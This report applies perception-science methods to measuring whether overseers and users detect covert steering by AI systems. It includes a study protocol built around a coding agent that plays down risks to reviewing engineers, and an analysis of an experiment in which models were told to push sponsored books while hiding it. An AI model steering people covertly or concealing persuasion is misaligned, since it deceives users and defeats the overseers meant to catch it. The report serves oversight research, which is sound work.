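A 2024 review distinguishes exhaustive measures of awareness, which detect all of it, from exclusive measures, which detect nothing else. Forced choice, in which people must pick an answer, is nearly exhaustive if there are enough trials, but it isn't exclusive, because unconscious processing may improve the guesses. Reports aren't exhaustive, because people withhold weak impressions. They may not be exclusive either, since people sometimes justify a choice by citing knowledge they never had.

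### Asking people to bet

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015), Peters and Lau tried to measure awareness without letting people's reluctance to report it distort the result. Nine people watched two brief, masked displays and judged whether a striped patch in each was tilted left or right. One display contained no patch, so any judgement about it was a guess. The observers also had to bet on whichever judgement they trusted more. Because they had to choose one of the two, they couldn't express any reluctance to claim awareness.

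Peters and Lau found that as soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance. If people can perceive without awareness, they should sometimes have judged the tilt better than chance while betting at random, because judging a real patch would have felt just like guessing about a blank. The result was much the same whether or not people knew that one display was blank. A control experiment that asked which display looked more visible, instead of asking for a bet, found the same pattern.

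People bet somewhat less well than they judged. When they got the tilt right 75% of the time, they bet on the display with the patch only 69% of the time. A simulated observer that made the best possible use of its evidence fell short in the same way, because the bet compares two noisy displays while judging the tilt depends on one. The gap therefore need not mean that people were partly unaware. Any comparison of reports with forced choices needs this kind of check, because two tasks can differ in difficulty even when people are equally aware in both.

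One objection is that people might have bet on a hunch, without any visual experience. Peters and Lau accept this and count a hunch as awareness as long as it tracks what was shown. Another objection, which Michel and others call the criterion content fallacy, is that someone may notice that one display contained something and bet on it without being aware of the tilt. A newer version of the task therefore puts a stimulus in both displays and the relevant feature in only one. The original result also comes from nine people looking at simple patches, a narrow basis for a claim about perception in general. It did, however, run against expert opinion. In an informal survey by Peters and Lau, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, though 64% thought nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

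### Does the person perceive it, or only part of the brain?

Even clear evidence of unconscious processing would leave open whether the person had perceived anything. The philosophers Phillips and Block mainly dispute this point in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, where they discuss continuous flash suppression. In this technique, a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye can keep a picture shown to the other out of awareness for several seconds. Block finds this convincing because people then do no better than chance at choosing which picture they were shown, and are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

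Block's main example is an experiment in which the hidden picture was a nude on one side of the screen. The experimenters inferred where viewers' attention went from how accurately they then judged a faint pattern on that side. The picture attracted or repelled attention roughly in line with viewers' sexual preferences. Block argues that a response so closely linked to someone's preferences belongs to the person.

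Phillips replies that the shift of attention may be a reflex, like the widening of a pupil. In that case the visual system registered the picture, but there is no good reason to say that the person saw it, because they could not use the information to decide what to do. He also warns that reports of seeing nothing are unreliable, since people may under-report when they lack confidence, are in a low mood or have preconceptions about the experiment. Block concedes that some of the other studies he cited had inadequate controls, but denies that perception has to be available for deliberate action. By the end both accept that the brain represents some of what the flashing hides, but they still disagree about whether the person perceives it.

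Oversight depends on information that someone can act on, whether or not perceiving something requires being able to act on it. If an overseer's pupils widen at a manipulative message but the overseer can't use that reaction, it offers no protection unless someone is monitoring their pupils.

### Do the two thresholds really differ?

Some of the apparent gap between the thresholds comes from how researchers compare them. Balsdon and Clifford showed masked digits to five experienced observers, including themselves. In separate tasks, the observers judged whether a digit was present, whether it was above or below 5, and whether its shape was round or straight. Their thresholds and sensitivity differed between tasks, which many researchers would have taken as evidence of unconscious perception. But a model in which observers either consciously saw the digit or guessed could explain these differences.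 The sample was small, and Balsdon and Clifford deliberately treated the conscious explanation as the default, but their result shows that a gap between thresholds isn't enough to establish unawareness.

The 2025 review by Jimenez and colleagues goes further and questions whether the subjective and objective thresholds always differ. Researchers have variously found the subjective threshold to be above the objective one, below it, or equal to it. In a recent experiment by several of the same authors, people both identified masked shapes and reported whether they had seen them. After the researchers converted both kinds of answer to d′, the values were similar within each block of trials and strongly correlated. They suggest that, on this common scale, reports and forced choices may measure awareness about equally well. This suggestion calls for some caution because later simulations raised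 doubts about converting reports to d′.

If the result holds up, much of the old dispute arose because researchers compared reports that included response bias with forced choices that largely excluded it. The result would help laboratory researchers more than overseers, because an overseer who is reluctant to report raises no alarm, even if researchers can correct for that reluctance afterwards.

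### What each threshold misses about overseers

Oversight depends on whether the overseer has usable evidence of the influence and whether they act on it. Whether a correct guess comes with any conscious experience matters in research on consciousness, but not here. Neither the reporting threshold nor the detection threshold captures both evidence and action, as three imaginary overseers show.

| Overseer | d′ | Correct choices when shown one steered and one clean episode | Steered episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged |
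|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 2 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Guessing | 0.18 | 55% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blind | 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |

The reluctant overseer half-suspects many steered episodes but stays silent about 84% of them. A subjective definition counts this overseer as unaware in all those cases, just like the blind overseer, who has no evidence. An objective definition separates these two, but it counts the guessing overseer as aware along with the reluctant one, because the guessing overseer is right 55% of the time. It does so even though the guessing overseer flags steered episodes hardly more often than clean ones and will almost never raise a useful alarm.

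The distinction matters because the overseers need different remedies. If the reluctant overseer lowered their standard until they flagged 5% of clean episodes, they would catch 64% of the steered ones. The guessing overseer would catch only 7% with the same standard, and needs better evidence, such as fuller transcripts. Michel draws a similar distinction using a weighing scale. Recalibrating a scale that reads too low lets it register light objects it had missed, but some objects are too light to move even a well-calibrated scale and need a different instrument.

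A company that relied on one threshold could mislead others or itself. Asking overseers whether they noticed anything will make steering look more covert than it is, because some will have had suspicions they don't mention. Schlicker and colleagues found that their answers also depend on how directly they are asked. A forced-choice test can make steering look less covert than it is, because a company could show that overseers beat chance and call the steering "detectable" even though nobody would have stopped it in practice.

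It therefore makes sense to use forced choice to measure how much evidence overseers have, and their flags during normal work to measure what they do with it. The complaint that forced choice isn't exclusive, because it also picks up unconscious evidence, is much weaker here, since any evidence that reaches the overseer's judgement is useful. The criterion content fallacy still matters, because if steered replies are longer than clean ones, overseers may pick them out by length, and the test will overestimate how well they would detect steering in replies of normal length.

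Hunches need separate treatment because an engineer who feels uneasy about a code change can ask for a second review without being able to say why. But the unease helps only if it is stronger when something is wrong. Researchers can test that with meta-d′, the d′ one would expect from how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind their answers. If it is much lower, they are often right without knowing when, so they can't tell which cases to escalate. Jimenez and colleagues warn that meta-d′ is noisy when there are few trials. A hunch may also not be enough where overseers have to justify stopping a system.

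### Influence that no detector could find

The thresholds for reporting and detecting influence both depend on the observer. Balsdon and Clifford point out that signal detection theory has no level of d′ at which awareness begins. The most conservative standard they discuss, from Neil Macmillan, requires the observer's false-alarm rate to equal their hit rate, so that d′ is zero. A different overseer or a piece of software might still do better with the same transcripts. The strictest possible standard for covertness is that no detector could tell steered episodes from clean ones.

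Mathematics has an exact measure for this, the total variation distance between two probability distributions. Imagine listing everything an AI system could write and noting how probable each output is when the system is steering, p, and when it isn't, q. A detector flags some of these outputs. Its hit rate, H, is the sum of p over the flagged outputs, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the sum of q over the same outputs. H − F is therefore the sum of p − q over whatever the detector flags. It is largest when the detector flags exactly those outputs for which p is greater than q. The total variation distance, TV, is this largest value, so for every detector

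H − F ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of steered and clean outputs is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If half of all episodes are steered, the best possible detector has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2.

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one brand to 20% of customers when it is clean and to 30% when it is steering, and an overseer sees only which brand it recommends. The total variation (TV) distance is then 0.1. The overseer's best strategy is to flag every recommendation of that brand, which catches 30% of steered episodes, wrongly flags 20% of clean ones and, with equal numbers of each, is correct 55% of the time. No training or software can raise that accuracy when the overseer judges from a single recommendation.

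Batches of recommendations are much easier to judge than single recommendations. If the overseer examines batches of 100 independent recommendations and flags any batch in which at least 25 recommend the brand, they will catch about 89% of steered batches and flag about 13% of clean ones. Because influence can be nearly undetectable in one conversation but fairly obvious across a hundred, a claim of covertness also has to specify how much the overseer could examine.

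Total variation also limits how effective steering can be while remaining undetectable. Suppose steering raises the share of customers who buy the brand by 10 percentage points, and the steered and unsteered customers are otherwise alike. A detector that flagged every conversation ending in a purchase would have an H − F of 0.1. Since the steering affected customers only through what the assistant wrote, TV for the conversations must be at least 0.1. If TV were zero, the steering would change nobody's behaviour. Block notes a similar tension in perception research, where the best evidence that someone saw a picture unconsciously would be that it had no effect on their visual system, but then they would not have perceived it at all.

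The bound still allows steering that affects many people and is hard to detect. Steering with a TV of 0.01 could change the decisions of up to 10,000 people in a million, while the best detector, judging one conversation at a time, would be right only 50.5% of the time. That detector also has to know how probable each output is with and without steering, which overseers rarely know. The bound holds only for an overseer who sees everything the customers see, and one who reads a summary may have much less evidence of steering.

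It is easier to show that steering is detectable than to show that it isn't. Reviewer A's rates in the previous section, 69% and 31%, show that TV is at least 0.38, apart from sampling error. Reviewer C flagged both kinds equally often, but that places no upper limit on TV, because another detector might have succeeded. TV also depends on what the detector can see. It could be close to 0 for an auditor who sees only the conversations and 1 for an auditor who can also read the assistant's hidden instructions.

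## How can a claim that influence went undetected be tested?

Psychologists test claims of undetected influence with the dissociation design, which takes two measurements. An indirect measure, such as a change in what people buy or approve, shows whether the influence had an effect. A direct measure, a question or task about the influence itself, shows whether anyone detected it. If behaviour changes but the direct measure shows no detection, researchers conclude that the influence went unnoticed.

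*Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this reasoning with an experiment on lie detection. Participants watched videos of suspects lying or telling the truth. When asked which suspects were lying, they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. They then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest", each shown after a brief flash of a suspect's picture. They were faster when the word matched what the suspect had done. The experimenters concluded that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously.

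A company might argue in the same way that its shopping assistant made customers buy more of one brand, although the customers could not tell that it had pushed the brand. The argument can fail because the direct question was poor or because the statistics were flawed. The evidence on both problems comes mostly from volunteers in psychology laboratories, who were neither overseers nor targets of an AI system, but the same mistakes would undermine a study of either group. If the overseer is a separate auditor, a study has to measure the effect in the targets and detection in the auditor.

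### What a fair direct measure needs

When researchers use the direct measure, they have to ask about the information that produced the influence, a condition that Jimenez and colleagues call the relevance criterion. Suppose the assistant steers customers by leaving out the cheapest product. If researchers ask whether the assistant was pushy, a customer who noticed that something was missing can still truthfully answer no.

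A well-known 1998 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues had this mismatch. They flashed a masked number before a visible one, and people were quicker to judge whether the visible number was above or below 5 when the masked number was on the same side of 5. But in the direct tasks, people judged only whether a number had appeared, and whether the masked item was a number or a string of letters. When Meyen and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had people judge whether the masked number was above or below 5.

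People also have to be asked before they forget, but asking too early can change the behaviour under study. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which, on every trial, people responded to a visible shape, identified a hidden shape that preceded it and rated how visible the hidden shape had been. They responded to the visible shape 160 milliseconds later than when they did one task at a time. The hidden shape's effect grew with the interval between the shapes when people did single tasks, but shrank with the interval when they did all three. Asking people after every message whether a chatbot is biased would probably disturb a conversation even more, because it would put them on their guard. It is safer to ask once, straight after the decision that the chatbot may have influenced.

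Finally, the direct measure must be at least as sensitive as the indirect one. Schmidt and colleagues compare an insensitive measure to a barometer whose needle sticks until someone knocks on the glass, so a steady reading doesn't show that the air pressure was steady.

People can also fail a direct test because they haven't learned how to do it, or because it seems hopeless and they stop trying. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic study in which people could not tell which way a masked arrow pointed, though it affected how fast they responded to the next arrow. In a first session with little training, six participants were close to chance at the three shortest of six intervals between the arrows. They then received training in which they had to answer ten easy trials in a row correctly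 before moving on to hard ones. Easy trials also stayed in the test so that nobody would give up. In the later sessions the group beat chance at all six intervals. Repeated practice and the larger amount of data must also have helped, but the result is a reason not to call something undetectable just because untrained people failed to detect it.

### A non-significant result does not mean zero

Small tests often miss real sensitivity, yet researchers often conclude that people detected nothing when d′ doesn't differ significantly from zero. In their repeat of the hidden-number experiment, Meyen and colleagues tested 24 people on 256 trials each and found a d′ of 0.26, clearly above zero. They then cut their data to the size of the original study, keeping the first seven people and the first 112 trials from each. The estimated d′ rose slightly, to 0.31, but no longer differed significantly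 from zero.

Tests of awareness often have too little statistical power to detect it. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) reports that Vadillo and colleagues pooled 67 experiments in which people learned to use repeated patterns in a visual search. None of the experiments had found significant awareness of the patterns, but the pooled results showed that participants were somewhat aware. The awareness tests had an average power of about 0.2, so they would miss a real effect about four times in five.

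The arithmetic shows how large a test has to be. Suppose an overseer judges n steered and n clean episodes, can barely tell them apart and flags about half of each. The standard error of a proportion near one half is √(0.25/n). The function z changes about 2.5 times as fast as the proportion there, so the standard error of each z is about √(1.57/n). Since d′ is the difference between two such values, their variances add up:

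standard error of d′ ≈ √(3.14/n)

With 50 steered and 50 clean episodes, the standard error of the estimated d′ is 0.25, and the 95% interval extends about 0.5 either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate is zero, the overseer's true d′ could be nearly 0.5, at which an unbiased overseer would be right 60% of the time.

No test can show that d′ is exactly zero. What a test can do is rule out any d′ large enough to matter, provided that the researchers say beforehand how large that is. Suppose they choose 0.2. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 0.2 is right 54% of the time in yes/no judgements, and 56% of the time when picking the steered episode from a pair. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a d′ of 0.2 or more when the true value is zero, they need

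n ≈ 3.14 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 490

steered episodes and as many clean ones. Here 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Steered episodes (and as many clean ones) | 95% interval if the estimate is 0 | Smallest d′ the test can rule out with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.49 | 0.62 |
| 100 | ±0.35 | 0.44 |
| 200 | ±0.25 | 0.31 |
| 490 | ±0.16 | 0.20 |
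| 1,940 | ±0.08 | 0.10 |

These numbers are too low for overseers who are reluctant to flag episodes. Someone who flags only 5% of episodes needs to judge nearly three times as many for the same precision, because so few flags give only a rough estimate of where the two curves lie. Forced choice avoids this problem, and 490 pairs give the same precision as an unbiased observer judging 490 steered and 490 clean episodes one at a time. If each participant has one conversation and answers one yes/no question, the study needs about 980 people. Having each person judge several episodes reduces the number of people needed but raises the number of judgements somewhat above 980, because people differ in ability.

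A d′ of 0.2 per episode is not always small enough to ignore, because batches of episodes are easier to judge than single ones. Over 100 independent episodes, either all steered or all clean, the combined d′ is 2. The limit should therefore be much lower for an auditor who reviews output in bulk than for a customer who has one conversation.

A Bayes factor can also support a claim of absence. It measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another, so it can favour a d′ of zero, as Jimenez and colleagues point out. But it depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. Suppose 50 steered and 50 clean episodes again give an estimate of exactly zero. If the rival hypothesis gives d′ a distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the data favour zero by only 2.2 to 1. If the standard deviation is 5, the same data favour zero by 20 to 1, because the rival hypothesis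 now puts most of its weight on implausibly large values. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues treated 10 to 1 as strong evidence. By that standard, a careless choice of rival hypothesis could make a test of 100 episodes look conclusive when it cannot exclude a d′ of 0.4. Researchers should therefore justify the rival hypothesis in advance and report the interval alongside the Bayes factor.

### Why researchers should not drop the people who noticed

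When a group does better than chance at detecting something, researchers often exclude those who detected it and analyse the rest, so that only people who apparently noticed nothing remain.

Suppose that 100 customers each look at 20 pairs of conversations and try to pick the steered one in each pair, and that every customer has a 60% chance of being right on any pair. About 24 of them will get 10 or fewer right by chance. If the researchers label these 24 "unaware" and find that the shopping assistant changed what they bought, the result will look like influence without awareness. But the 24 can detect steering as well as the other customers, and on a second test they would be right about 60% of the time.

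People with extreme scores on one noisy test tend to score closer to the average on another, which is called regression to the mean. *Progressing, not regressing* explains that a group chosen for its low awareness scores will include aware people whose scores fell below the cut-off because of measurement error. Their behaviour still shows the effect of what they noticed.

Shanks demonstrated the problem with 200 simulated participants. Each had a single level of knowledge that determined both how aware they were and how strongly they responded, and he added random error to both scores. The average response was 101. Among participants whose awareness score was zero or below, it was still 64, although the simulation contained no unconscious process. He also examined one experiment from a study that claimed people can do arithmetic unconsciously. In that experiment, 34 of 42 participants scored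 above chance on the awareness test, and the researchers excluded 25 people before finding an effect in the other 17. Shanks calculated that the effect was not significantly larger than regression to the mean would produce, though it came close.

Selecting trials instead of people causes a similar problem. Many studies keep only the trials on which people reported seeing nothing. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, people identified the hidden shape correctly on 59% of the trials with the lowest visibility rating, but on 69% of all trials, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1. They argue that even the 59% is misleading, because any observer will have some trials on which the evidence happens to be weak, and performance on those trials doesn't show how well the observer can tell the two shapes apart in general. Schmidt (2015) had already pointed out in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*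 that a more lenient criterion could turn a miss into a hit on the same evidence. An AI study that analyses only the users who answered "no" to "was the assistant biased?" therefore hasn't shown that those users were unable to tell.

Guidelines by Stockart and 31 co-authors still allow selection if researchers correct for misclassified trials. Schmidt and colleagues object that the corrections require strong assumptions, for example that people are either fully aware or fully unaware. Shanks advises taking two independent measures of awareness, one to select the low scorers and the other to check how aware they were. In the example above, the second measure would show that the 24 "unaware" customers were not really unaware.

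In the 1990s, Greenwald and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to keep all participants, plot each person's effect against their d′, fit a straight line by regression and read off the effect at a d′ of zero. If the line is still above zero there, people with no sensitivity should still show an effect. But random error in d′ flattens the line, which raises it at a d′ of zero. In Shanks's simulation, the true line passes through zero, but the fitted line would put the effect at about 92 for someone with no awareness (this report's calculation from his equations).

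Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*, describe a Bayesian model by Goldstein and colleagues that estimates the error in both measures and corrects the line for it. Jimenez and colleagues warn that the model will still attribute conscious effects to unconscious processing if the direct measure is poor, because the awareness question was too hard or asked about the wrong thing. Prieto and colleagues applied this model and another recent method to the same four experiments and reached different conclusions about how much people had processed unconsciously. Researchers should therefore specify their analysis before collecting data. Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017), in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing*, argue that a free choice among methods inevitably leads researchers to overestimate unconscious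 effects.

### Putting the effect and its detection on one scale

Even when researchers keep every participant in the analysis, they can go wrong by comparing a significant effect with a non-significant one. Suppose 1,000 customers talk to a steered shopping assistant and 1,000 to a clean one, and 30% and 20% of them, respectively, buy the promoted brand. The researchers then ask 50 customers from each group whether the assistant was pushing the brand, and again 30% and 20% say yes. Purchases and answers distinguish steered from clean conversations equally well, with a d′ of 0.32 for each, but only the difference in purchases is significant because far fewer customers were asked the question. Researchers who compare only significance could wrongly conclude that the steering worked on people who could not detect it.

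Meyen and colleagues make the point with newborn babies. Boys are slightly heavier than girls on average, and someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right about 55% of the time. With 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the difference between the average weights is unmistakable. But both results come from the same weights, so the clear difference in averages doesn't mean that people know more about the babies' sex when they read the scales than when they guess.

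Researchers can fix this by calculating d′ for the indirect measure too. In response-time experiments, they can split each person's times at the median, guess that the faster half came from trials where the hidden and visible items matched, and count how often this is right. When Franz and von Luxburg did this for the lie-detection experiment, they identified liars correctly from response times 50.6% of the time. This was not significantly better than the 49.6% people achieved by judging directly, so the data did not support the claim that unconscious lie detection is superior.

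Splitting at the median discards information. Schmidt and colleagues prefer to divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which gives d′. This is convenient for persuasion studies, which often report effects in this form. If steering moves attitudes by 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20, d′ is 0.2. Someone who tried to guess from a person's attitude whether that person had been steered would be right only 54% of the time, even if the study was large enough to make the effect highly statistically significant.

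Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 44 comparisons in which 15 influential studies had claimed unconscious effects. The indirect measure was significantly more sensitive than the direct one in only 8 of the 44. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, found the same in only 8 of 80 comparisons from brain-imaging studies. Where the method allowed a choice, both teams chose in favour of the original claims.

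Critics reply that this comparison has too little statistical power. Streicher and colleagues accept that power is often low but recommend collecting more data on the direct measure, which is also the easier one to collect. Low power does limit what the reanalyses show. A non-significant difference between two sensitivities does not prove that they are equal, just as a non-significant d′ does not prove that d′ is zero, so most of the 124 comparisons are undecided. Better data can support a claim of undetected influence. After their training, each of Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues' six participants showed an effect of the hidden arrow that exceeded their ability to identify it at one or more intervals, and three of them identified it only at chance at some of those intervals.

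An oversight study may not need this comparison. If reviewers' d′ is reliably below the limit that matters, the steering went undetected for practical purposes, whatever the size of its effect. The comparison is needed for the stronger claim that people were influenced by more than they could detect.

### Double dissociations

Researchers can avoid having to prove that d′ is zero by looking for a double dissociation, in which a change strengthens the indirect effect while weakening detection. In some experiments with masked shapes, lengthening the interval before the mask makes the hidden shape affect responses more, even though people become worse at identifying it. If both measures depended on a single source of information, and more information could only raise them, they could not move in opposite directions. Schmidt and colleagues favour this design because it works with clearly visible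 stimuli and with imperfect measures, provided that the measures don't systematically move in the wrong direction.

Suppose a blunt version of the shopping assistant raises a brand's sales by 5 percentage points and customers detect the steering with a d′ of 1, while a subtler version raises sales by 9 points with a d′ of 0.5. This would worry an overseer, since it would show that a developer can make steering more effective and harder to detect at the same time. This conclusion has to be based on d′ rather than the number of complaints.

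However, a double dissociation is weaker evidence of unconscious influence for persuasion than for flashed shapes. Seeing a shape more clearly is unlikely to weaken its effect, but people who notice a sales pitch may resist it. The blunt assistant might therefore sell less because customers recognized the pitch, with no unconscious process involved. A d′ of 0.5 also indicates some detection, so the result would not show that the subtle version went unnoticed.

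### What confidence adds

Meta-d′ tests whether an overseer's hunches can be trusted. To calculate it, researchers sort the overseer's answers into right and wrong and find the share of each that the overseer was confident about. They then work out what d′ an ideal observer would need to produce those shares.

For example, suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1 and no response bias, and so is right 69% of the time. If their confidence reflected all their evidence, their meta-d′ would also be 1, and they might be confident about 45% of their right answers and 22% of their wrong ones. If they were instead confident about 38% of their right answers and 26% of their wrong ones, their meta-d′ would be about 0.5. If they were equally confident about right and wrong answers, their meta-d′ would be 0.

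Meta-d′ uses all the confidence levels together, so it avoids the error, described by Schmidt and colleagues, of calculating a separate d′ for the unsure answers and treating it as sensitivity without awareness. Unsure answers come from the region where the two curves overlap most, so their d′ is bound to look low. But meta-d′ can't establish that steering is undetectable. When d′ is near zero, confidence ratings have almost no accuracy to reflect, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ becomes very unstable. Meta-d′ is most useful when a few reviewers each judge hundreds of episodes.

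### A protocol for an AI study

Suppose a company wants to know whether its engineers would notice a coding agent steering them. The agent writes summaries of proposed code changes, and the engineers approve or reject each change. In the steered summaries, the agent plays down a risky permission. The engineers are both the agent's overseers and the targets of its influence.

1. Before collecting data, the researchers state who the observers are, what they can see and what they might miss. They also fix the largest d′ they are willing to ignore, the number of participants and the analysis.
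2. They prepare steered and clean summaries of similar length and tone, and have independent readers who know the code check that the steered ones really do play down the permission. They assign half the engineers to clean summaries. Without this group there is no false-alarm rate, and 91% of the authors of the Stockart guidelines recommend the equivalent in perception experiments, trials with no stimulus.
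3. Each engineer reviews one change in the ordinary way, with the usual means of raising a concern. Nobody mentions steering. The difference in approval rates between the groups is the indirect measure, and the concerns they raise show what would happen in practice.
4. Straight after the decision, the researchers ask an open question, such as "Did anything about the summary stand out?" It has to come first because more specific questions would give the answer away. People who don't know which summary each engineer saw score the replies, and suspicions about clean summaries count as false alarms.
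5. They then ask everyone, "Did the summary play down a risk?", with a yes/no answer and a confidence rating. This question names the information that did the work. The ratings make it possible to draw an ROC curve for the group.
6. Finally, everyone does a forced choice, including those who noticed nothing and those who noticed at once. The researchers explain what the steering looks like, give some practice with feedback, and show new pairs of summaries, one steered and one clean. The summaries in a pair should describe different code changes, because engineers who saw two versions of the same summary could simply spot the altered sentence. A few blatant examples show whether people understood the task and kept trying.
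7. The analysis keeps every participant. It gives d′ with its interval for the yes/no question and the forced choice, and converts the difference in approvals to the same scale.

The yes/no question needs more engineers than the forced-choice question. With one summary per engineer, ruling out a yes/no d′ of 0.2 takes about 490 engineers in each group, or more if few of them say yes. Two forced-choice pairs from each of those 980 people would rule out a d′ of about 0.1. Few companies could spare that many engineers. A study with 50 engineers and 10 pairs each could still rule out a forced-choice d′ of roughly 0.2 if the engineers did not differ much in ability, but its yes/no estimate would have a wide interval.

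The forced choice deliberately tests engineers who know what to look for, which gives them an advantage over colleagues doing ordinary work. If they still fail to detect the influence, that is much stronger evidence than a lack of reports from ordinary review. The table shows how to interpret some possible results if the researchers had set their limit at 0.2 and the yes/no question had given a d′ close to zero.

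| Approvals of the risky change | Forced-choice d′ | Upper limit (one-sided 95%) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher with steering | 1.0 | 1.1 | The engineers missed the steering during the review but can detect it when they know what to look for |
| Higher with steering | 0.05 | 0.18 | These engineers cannot usefully detect the steering from single summaries |
| Higher with steering | 0.1 | 0.5 | Undecided, and the study needs more pairs |
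| No clear difference | 0.05 | 0.18 | The engineers cannot usefully detect the steering, but the study has not shown that it influenced them |

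## Do people notice when an AI system steers them or the work they review?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in an online bookshop that comes close to the protocol described above. It measured what people chose and whether they noticed anything, and compared people whom an AI system had steered hard with people who had met little steering. The experiment did not include a forced choice for people who reported noticing nothing, which changes how to read its best-known result.

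### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. Each chose a book they expected to receive after the study. A computer had picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored". The participants were targets of the steering, and nobody had asked them to look out for it.

About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five language models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In the placement condition, the assistant listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the blunt persuasion condition, the researchers told the model to push the sponsored book hard and never admit doing so. In the concealed persuasion condition, they also told it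 to be subtle enough to avoid suspicion. People in the last group talked to a similarly forceful assistant, but they were warned that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label.

Afterwards, the survey asked people whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of every book recommended to them and marked the ones the system had seemed to favour. Their detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. People who said no scored zero.

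| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Marked books that were sponsored (people who reported bias) | Detection score (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, blunt persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

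Blunt persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, raising it 38.8 percentage points above the search condition. When the assistant concealed its persuasion, the increase was less than half as large, at 18.3 points. The subtler assistant was harder to detect but also less effective. It would be more worrying if steering got stronger as it got harder to notice.

The concealed group's detection score was under 10%, although marking books at random would score about 20%, because one book in five was sponsored. The group scored below chance only because the 85% of its members who said no automatically got zero. Salvi and colleagues cite the score to conclude that concealment makes the influence "nearly invisible". If those who said no had marked books at random, the group's average would have been about 27%. If they had picked out the sponsored books as well as those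 who said yes, it would have been 68% (this report's calculation). The experiment can't show where between these figures the group's actual ability to detect sponsored books lies, because the survey never asked those who said no to choose.

In the labelled condition, 60% of people said they had noticed no bias, even though everyone had been shown a warning and labels. Some may have overlooked both. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to how the assistant argued. Others may have thought that a labelled advertisement isn't bias. If either of these last two explanations is right, a report of no bias is poor evidence that someone didn't know the assistant was promoting books.

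### Separating sensitivity from reluctance

The search condition gives an approximate false-alarm rate of 11.7%, the share of people there who reported bias. The rate is approximate because sponsored books took the first two of the ten places on each page, which could have steered people. But people in this condition chose sponsored books only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance, and the difference was not significant. Those who reported bias were also barely better than chance at saying which books the page favoured, so most of their reports look like false alarms.

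The values below are this report's calculation from the published rates, with the search condition as the clean one. The last column treats a sponsored choice as if it were a flag.

| Compared with search | d′ from reports of bias | c | d′ from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt persuasion | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Labelled persuasion | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Concealed persuasion | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.52 |

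With concealed persuasion, people in the steered group were barely more likely to report bias than people in the search group. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so participants may have been unable to detect the steering or modestly sensitive to it. They used a strict criterion, meaning they were reluctant to report bias, but even without that reluctance, a d′ of 0.14 would make them right only about 53% of the time.

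Choices separate the same two groups much better than reports do (d′ of 0.52 versus 0.14), as one would expect if people were influenced by more than they could detect. The gap is larger than sampling error would usually produce, at least if choices and reports are treated as independent. The evidence is weaker when the placement condition is the comparison. That group also used a chatbot, so the comparison isolates the persuasion better, although listing the sponsored book first had a small effect of its own. The d′ is then 0.38 for choices and 0.19 for reports, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence that concealed persuasion influenced people more than they could detect therefore depends on which baseline is used, and both are imperfect.

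The books people marked show that some of the concealed group did notice something. If everyone who noticed the steering marked only sponsored books, and everyone else who said yes marked books at random, then about 9% of the concealed group noticed it, compared with less than 1% of the search group (this report's calculation). The 9% figure may be somewhat too high, because people who merely marked the book they had chosen would often have been right by accident. Still, the yes/no answers alone understate what this group detected, because they count correct and baseless suspicions equally.

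A few people in the search group seem to have spotted the placement of sponsored books. Correcting the group's false-alarm rate for them in the same way raises the d′ for concealed persuasion only from 0.14 to 0.17, so the mild steering in the search condition is a much smaller problem than the lack of a forced choice.

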